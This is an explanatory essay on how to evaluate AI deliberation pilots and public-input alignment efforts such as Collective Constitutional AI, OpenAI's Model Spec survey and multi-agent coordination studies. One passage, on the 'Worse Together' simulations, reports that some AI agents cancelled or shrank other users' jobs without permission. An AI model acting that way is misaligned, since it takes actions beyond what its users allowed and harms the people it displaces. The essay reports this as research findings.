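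An outside evaluator can also lack independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks who sets the tasks and the scoring, who controls the data, funding and access to the model, and whether the evaluators are free to publish and repeat their work. In one international test of AI agents, Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing but didn't set the scoring, and the tests ran on the lead participant's platform. A university that can see a city's pilot only through the supplier's dashboard would be in a similar position. It helps if the funder doesn't choose the evaluator. For the Irish Citizens' Assembly, the prime minister's department paid for the research, but the Irish Research Council ran the award process.

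The OECD's guidelines also recommend that evaluators compare members with census data, use transcripts to measure who spoke, and check that the final report includes views the majority rejected. Any formula that an online tool uses to count votes or preferences should be explicit, and its results should be open to audit. Nobody can read a language model like a formula, so the nearest equivalent is a record of the exact model, its instructions, and everything it received and produced.

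### Can anyone repeat it?

Those records also let other people rerun the analysis. Li and colleagues published their prompts and used a model that anyone can download, so another team could run the same chatbot years later. Parisi and colleagues named the exact commercial models they used, which is good practice, but a company can withdraw such models. The original comments matter as much as the software. California treats the release of its data, code and methods as a "key principle", according to Government Technology. If comments could identify people, an authority can give approved researchers access instead of publishing everything.

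Models often change between pilots. Suppose 70% of participants find their point in a city's AI summary in spring, and 85% do in autumn, after the supplier installs a new model. The new model may be better, but the autumn topic may also have been simpler. To find out, the city could run both models on both sets of comments and have people check all the summaries without knowing which model wrote them.

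That method doesn't work for a moderator, because an old transcript can't show how people would have answered a different question. The city would have to assign new groups at random to the old and new versions of the moderator, which is possible only if the old version still exists.

A pilot's results depend as much on the participants as on the AI model. Spada and Peixoto point out that once members of an assembly start talking, one persuasive person or an early misunderstanding can affect the whole group. A second assembly from the same population, with the same software and information, might therefore recommend something else. Running several separate groups on the same question would show how much the results vary. This is easier when the groups choose from a fixed list, because proposals they write themselves are hard to combine.

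Unpublished failures can make a tool look more reliable than it is. Suppose 20 cities try a useless tool, and each has a 5% chance of getting an impressive result by luck. On average, one city will. If only that city publishes, the public record will contain one success and no failures. Suppliers and the officials who approved the spending both have a reason not to publicize a failed pilot.

Nobody knows how many AI pilots have disappeared in this way. A reader can look for trials that an authority announced but never reported on, and treat them as missing evidence rather than failures. Authorities could prevent much of this by publicly listing each pilot before it starts, with the main outcome it will measure and a date for the report, and by making publication a condition of the supplier's contract. Enríquez and colleagues, who include developers of deliberation.io, accept that the successes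 so far come from carefully planned trials of individual tools, and that these tools may not yet work reliably in everyday use.

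## What pilots can and cannot show about alignment to groups

Whether an AI system serves a group is too broad a question for a single trial to answer. It is easier to test as four smaller ones:

- Does the system record each person's view correctly?
- Does it combine those views by a rule the group would accept?
- Does it respond when people object?
- Does it, or the authority using it, act on the result?

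A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the five-person example, a mediator could record every rating correctly and still choose the option that two people rated at zero, using a rule those two would never have accepted.

The pilots have produced the most evidence on how accurately AI records people's views. British evaluators compared thousands of Consult's labels with reviewers' choices, and assembly members in Esch corrected summaries of their own discussions. But evaluators have rarely asked the people who wrote the comments whether the software got their views right.

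There is much less evidence on whether groups accept the rule for combining views, because organisers nearly always chose it for them. Anthis and colleagues did let 746 recruited people compare three ways of dividing a budget. But people who have seen what a procedure produced may approve of it because they like the result. Organisers could avoid this by asking participants to choose a rule before anyone knows which option it favours.

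Several systems let people object to a text. The Habermas Machine rewrote its statements after people critiqued them, and Habermolt recalculates the outcome when a user corrects an agent, though very few users do. Objecting to the system itself is harder. Arbitrum's members cut the AI agents' voting power, but they used an ordinary vote, not a mechanism built into the agents.

The pilots provide the least evidence about acting on the result because, except in budget votes and Arbitrum, what happened next depended more on officials than on the AI.

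In all these cases, the group was deciding about matters such as roads or prisons, not about the AI itself. A few companies have instead asked the public how an AI system should behave. These exercises could in principle address all four questions, because the company that collects the views also controls the system meant to follow them.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the first large exercise of this kind in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and geography.

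Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which moderators kept 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and proposals they thought training could not carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity. An agent that can send email could report such activity, so the same proposal would now have to be decided on its merits.

Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by Polis's cross-group score. They took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. If agreement was equal in both groups, about 85% of each group agreed (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

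In Anthropic's training method, an AI picks the response in each pair that better fits written principles like these, and the model learns to produce responses like the ones picked. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. This comparison is better than those in most civic pilots, because only the constitution can explain a consistent difference between the models.

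The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well in mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmful the two models were. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the scientific consensus, while the other refused to answer.

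These results show that public input changed a model's behaviour, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully the model followed the public's rules. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, although people often disagree most about such conflicts.

How well a model matches the public depends on what is measured. On political survey questions, the public's model was two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. That makes it a worse match for the public's political views but arguably a better match for the public's request for impartiality.

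*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the chosen principles govern the model even when the person using it disagreed with them. The cross-group score reduces this problem by requiring support in both groups, but doesn't remove it. About one person in seven had not agreed with a principle at the cut-off, which the model would still apply to everyone.

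### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In 2025, OpenAI asked for public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, but did not read the Spec itself.

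An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how one model applied the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Spec.

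OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the AI's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher wrote the proposals, and a model checked them against people's written reasons. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

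OpenAI made the final decisions in an internal review. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. It rejected more personally tailored political content because of the risk of mass targeting and deferred a proposal to allow erotica for adults, though many participants had supported allowing both.

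OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with the participants, so they couldn't object to its interpretation. Changing the Model Spec also doesn't guarantee that a model will change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that staff from across the company approve changes, and that the models in use do not yet fully follow the document. Training can lag behind the text and never covers every situation.

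### Successors in 2026

The follow-up to OpenAI's survey focused on the reasons behind people's choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used criteria, such as "give arguments on both sides", that about 1,000 participants had written or rated for each prompt. Removing unusable entries left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers also made a condensed version with up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt.

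In a test of the criteria on new responses, 982 people took part, 297 of them for the first time. When the criteria scored two responses differently, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Some gap is normal because averaging hides personal differences, but it means a system can describe a group's preferences fairly well and those of many members less well.

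The condensed list of criteria matched the crowd about as well as the full one, but it left out some disagreements. On a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asked for no religious commentary and another asked for Islamic context. The condensed list doesn't mention religion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed list often reflects the dominant views among their participants. They used the criteria to score existing models, not to train new ones.

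*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes keeping such disagreements in the document by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. An organisation could then revise contested provisions as opinion changes, and would not have to present a narrow majority's choice as a consensus. The proposal has so far been tested only in simulation.

### Three standards for one result

Even full answers to the four questions wouldn't settle what alignment to a group means. One view is that a system is aligned if it matches the group's combined preferences, as in the weighted sum that Yang and colleagues use. This gives developers something to measure, and nobody has to judge whether people's preferences are good. The main weakness of this view is that a system could do well by changing people's preferences instead of satisfying them.

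Others judge whether the procedure is fair. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to identify principles that people widely consider fair, rather than to find the true moral theory. People might accept a result they had voted against if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. But somebody has to choose the process, and a fair one can still produce a harmful decision.

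Researchers can test whether people accept a shared rule by asking about it separately from their own preferences. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 51 participants compared two algorithm-generated constitutions. They chose one for themselves and, in a separate question, one for governing AI in the United States.

On the deliberative view, preferences can change, and a system should serve the views people reach after weighing reasons. Tessler and colleagues give an example from before language models, the US rules for allocating donated kidneys. Critics worried that the existing system treated elderly people unfairly and ignored differences in medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. Adding up people's first reactions seems unlikely to have produced that formula. But the process took 20 years,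 and few AI developers would wait that long.

These positions can lead to different conclusions about the same pilot. In the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Suppose an official wants to know whether a statement in favour of easier asylum is aligned with that group.

If alignment means matching preferences, the outcome was not aligned with the opinions people held beforehand and was barely aligned with those they held afterwards. This definition doesn't determine which opinions to use. If alignment depends on the procedure, the rise in agreement is neither good nor bad in itself. It matters more that everyone could write, rank and criticise, and that the researchers had chosen the voting rule for them.

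On the deliberative view, the rise is good news only if people changed their minds for good reasons. It is uncertain whether they did, because the assembly had no expert evidence and no comparison group. To satisfy all three positions, an organiser would need to record people's opinions at several dates, how the procedure treated each person, and why people changed their minds.

### One agent each or one for everyone

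A system can also represent every individual well and still serve the group badly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI agents can fail the people they act for. An agent may not act on its own user's preferences, which is a problem of control, or the agents may not work well together, which is a problem of cooperation. Studies of AI representatives have mostly looked for problems of control.

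Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested the second in 77 simulated scenarios with five recent models. The agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a deadline for releasing software. In some runs each user had their own agent, and in others a single coordinator acted for everyone. These are the results for two Claude models in three of the settings, with agents that could message one another:

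| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Release deadline | Share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

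In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The agents failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to 16. In the group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but that agent had often already ordered by the time the message entered its working context. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better without direct messages, probably because they could still read shared patient notes.

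Some agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher on combined value than runs of the same scenario without it, but the interference would be hard to defend as a fair procedure.

Separate agents don't have to do worse than a coordinator. Clearer instructions raised the clinic teams to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above their coordinators. For group orders, a software check that made an agent read its messages before paying fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while rerunning them without the check fixed 46%. But each remedy suited a particular setting, and someone needs the authority to impose it. A common goal isn't enough either, because Anthropic found in other simulations that teams of agents working together reached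 more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent.

*Worse Together* had no human participants, which favours the coordinator. Real users would have to tell a single system everything relevant and trust whoever runs it, and rival companies or political opponents might refuse.

None of the pilots described so far made this comparison. The experiment by Anthis and colleagues came closest, since people could send an agent or give their views to a single AI system. But it produced a budget plan, and the agents didn't have to act while a shared resource ran out. Arbitrum's agents did share something valuable, their pooled votes, but nobody compared the agents with a coordinator.

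### What changes when the stakes rise

Few participants in a small trial have a reason to cheat. In the 2023 constitution exercise, for example, participants voted on rules for a research model. If the same vote controlled a chatbot that millions of people use, companies and political campaigns would have good reason to organise supporters. When Arbitrum gave its users control over valuable votes, someone soon created fake accounts.

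*Living constitutions* reports that its process withstood a simulated population in which half the citizens were bad actors. That result assumes that 75% of the smaller deliberating body has good intentions. A lottery drawing 20 members from that population would have only about a 2% chance of selecting at least 15 with good intentions. The process therefore needs some way to keep bad actors out of that body, and a simulation can't show whether real bad actors would get around it.

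Low-stakes trials also show little about how an operator behaves when the public wants something that would cost it money. OpenAI had sensible reasons for refusing personally tailored political content, but the refusal confirms that the company can overrule participants. A harder test would be a popular rule that made people use its product less. OpenAI could allow such a test by stating in advance what kinds of proposal it will adopt and publishing its reasons for every refusal.

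Competition might restrain operators. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that providers with their own aims can still give each user results comparable to those from a perfectly aligned model, if the models are personalised and certain assumptions hold. But the users in their analysis can choose between providers, while residents answering a city's consultation normally have to use the tool the city bought. Kulveit (2025) argues that even giving everyone a loyal AI representative would help only marginally, because states and corporations also pursue their own goals.

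A group's decision can harm people outside the group. OpenAI notes that participants in its survey judged differences in behaviour without weighing trade-offs between principles, so they could support erotica without considering children's safety. A system that matched their preferences exactly would not account for that safety. Researchers can include outsiders in the measure of success, as Paliskara and colleagues did by counting a clinic booking as a success only if the patient it displaced got a new appointment.

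Finally, most trials are short. A round with the Habermas Machine takes about 15 minutes, but a personal agent could act for years. Jarrett and colleagues note that small differences between an agent and its user can compound over repeated interactions. Even without compounding, an agent that is right 98% of the time has only a 13% chance of making 100 independent decisions without a mistake. The user's views may also change over that time.

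### Failures that simulations miss

The usual defense of small pilots is that real people behave in ways nobody thought to simulate. In early tests of the 2023 exercise, participants who saw no example statements were often confused and proposed rules that were out of scope. People who had never heard of generative AI gave unusable data even after the researchers tried to explain it, so the researchers excluded them from the main exercise. Simulated participants would probably have understood the task, so the researchers might never have noticed that their process didn't work for part of the public.

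Other pilots produced similar surprises. Arbitrum's delegates, for example, objected that nobody had authorised AI voting. A simulation of voting accuracy would not have produced that complaint.

This reply is convincing for failures that appear when people first use a system, but weaker for rare or deliberate ones. If 30 discussions have no manipulation, the true rate could still be almost one in ten at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit also applies only to discussions with similar stakes.

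Organisers can make a small pilot more demanding without putting the public at risk. They could pay a few participants to push for a secret outcome, then see whether the system or the other participants notice. They could give each person an agent and a share of a small real budget, run other groups with a single coordinator, and continue for several months. Telling everyone beforehand that some participants may have hidden instructions would avoid deceiving them, but it would make them more suspicious than usual.
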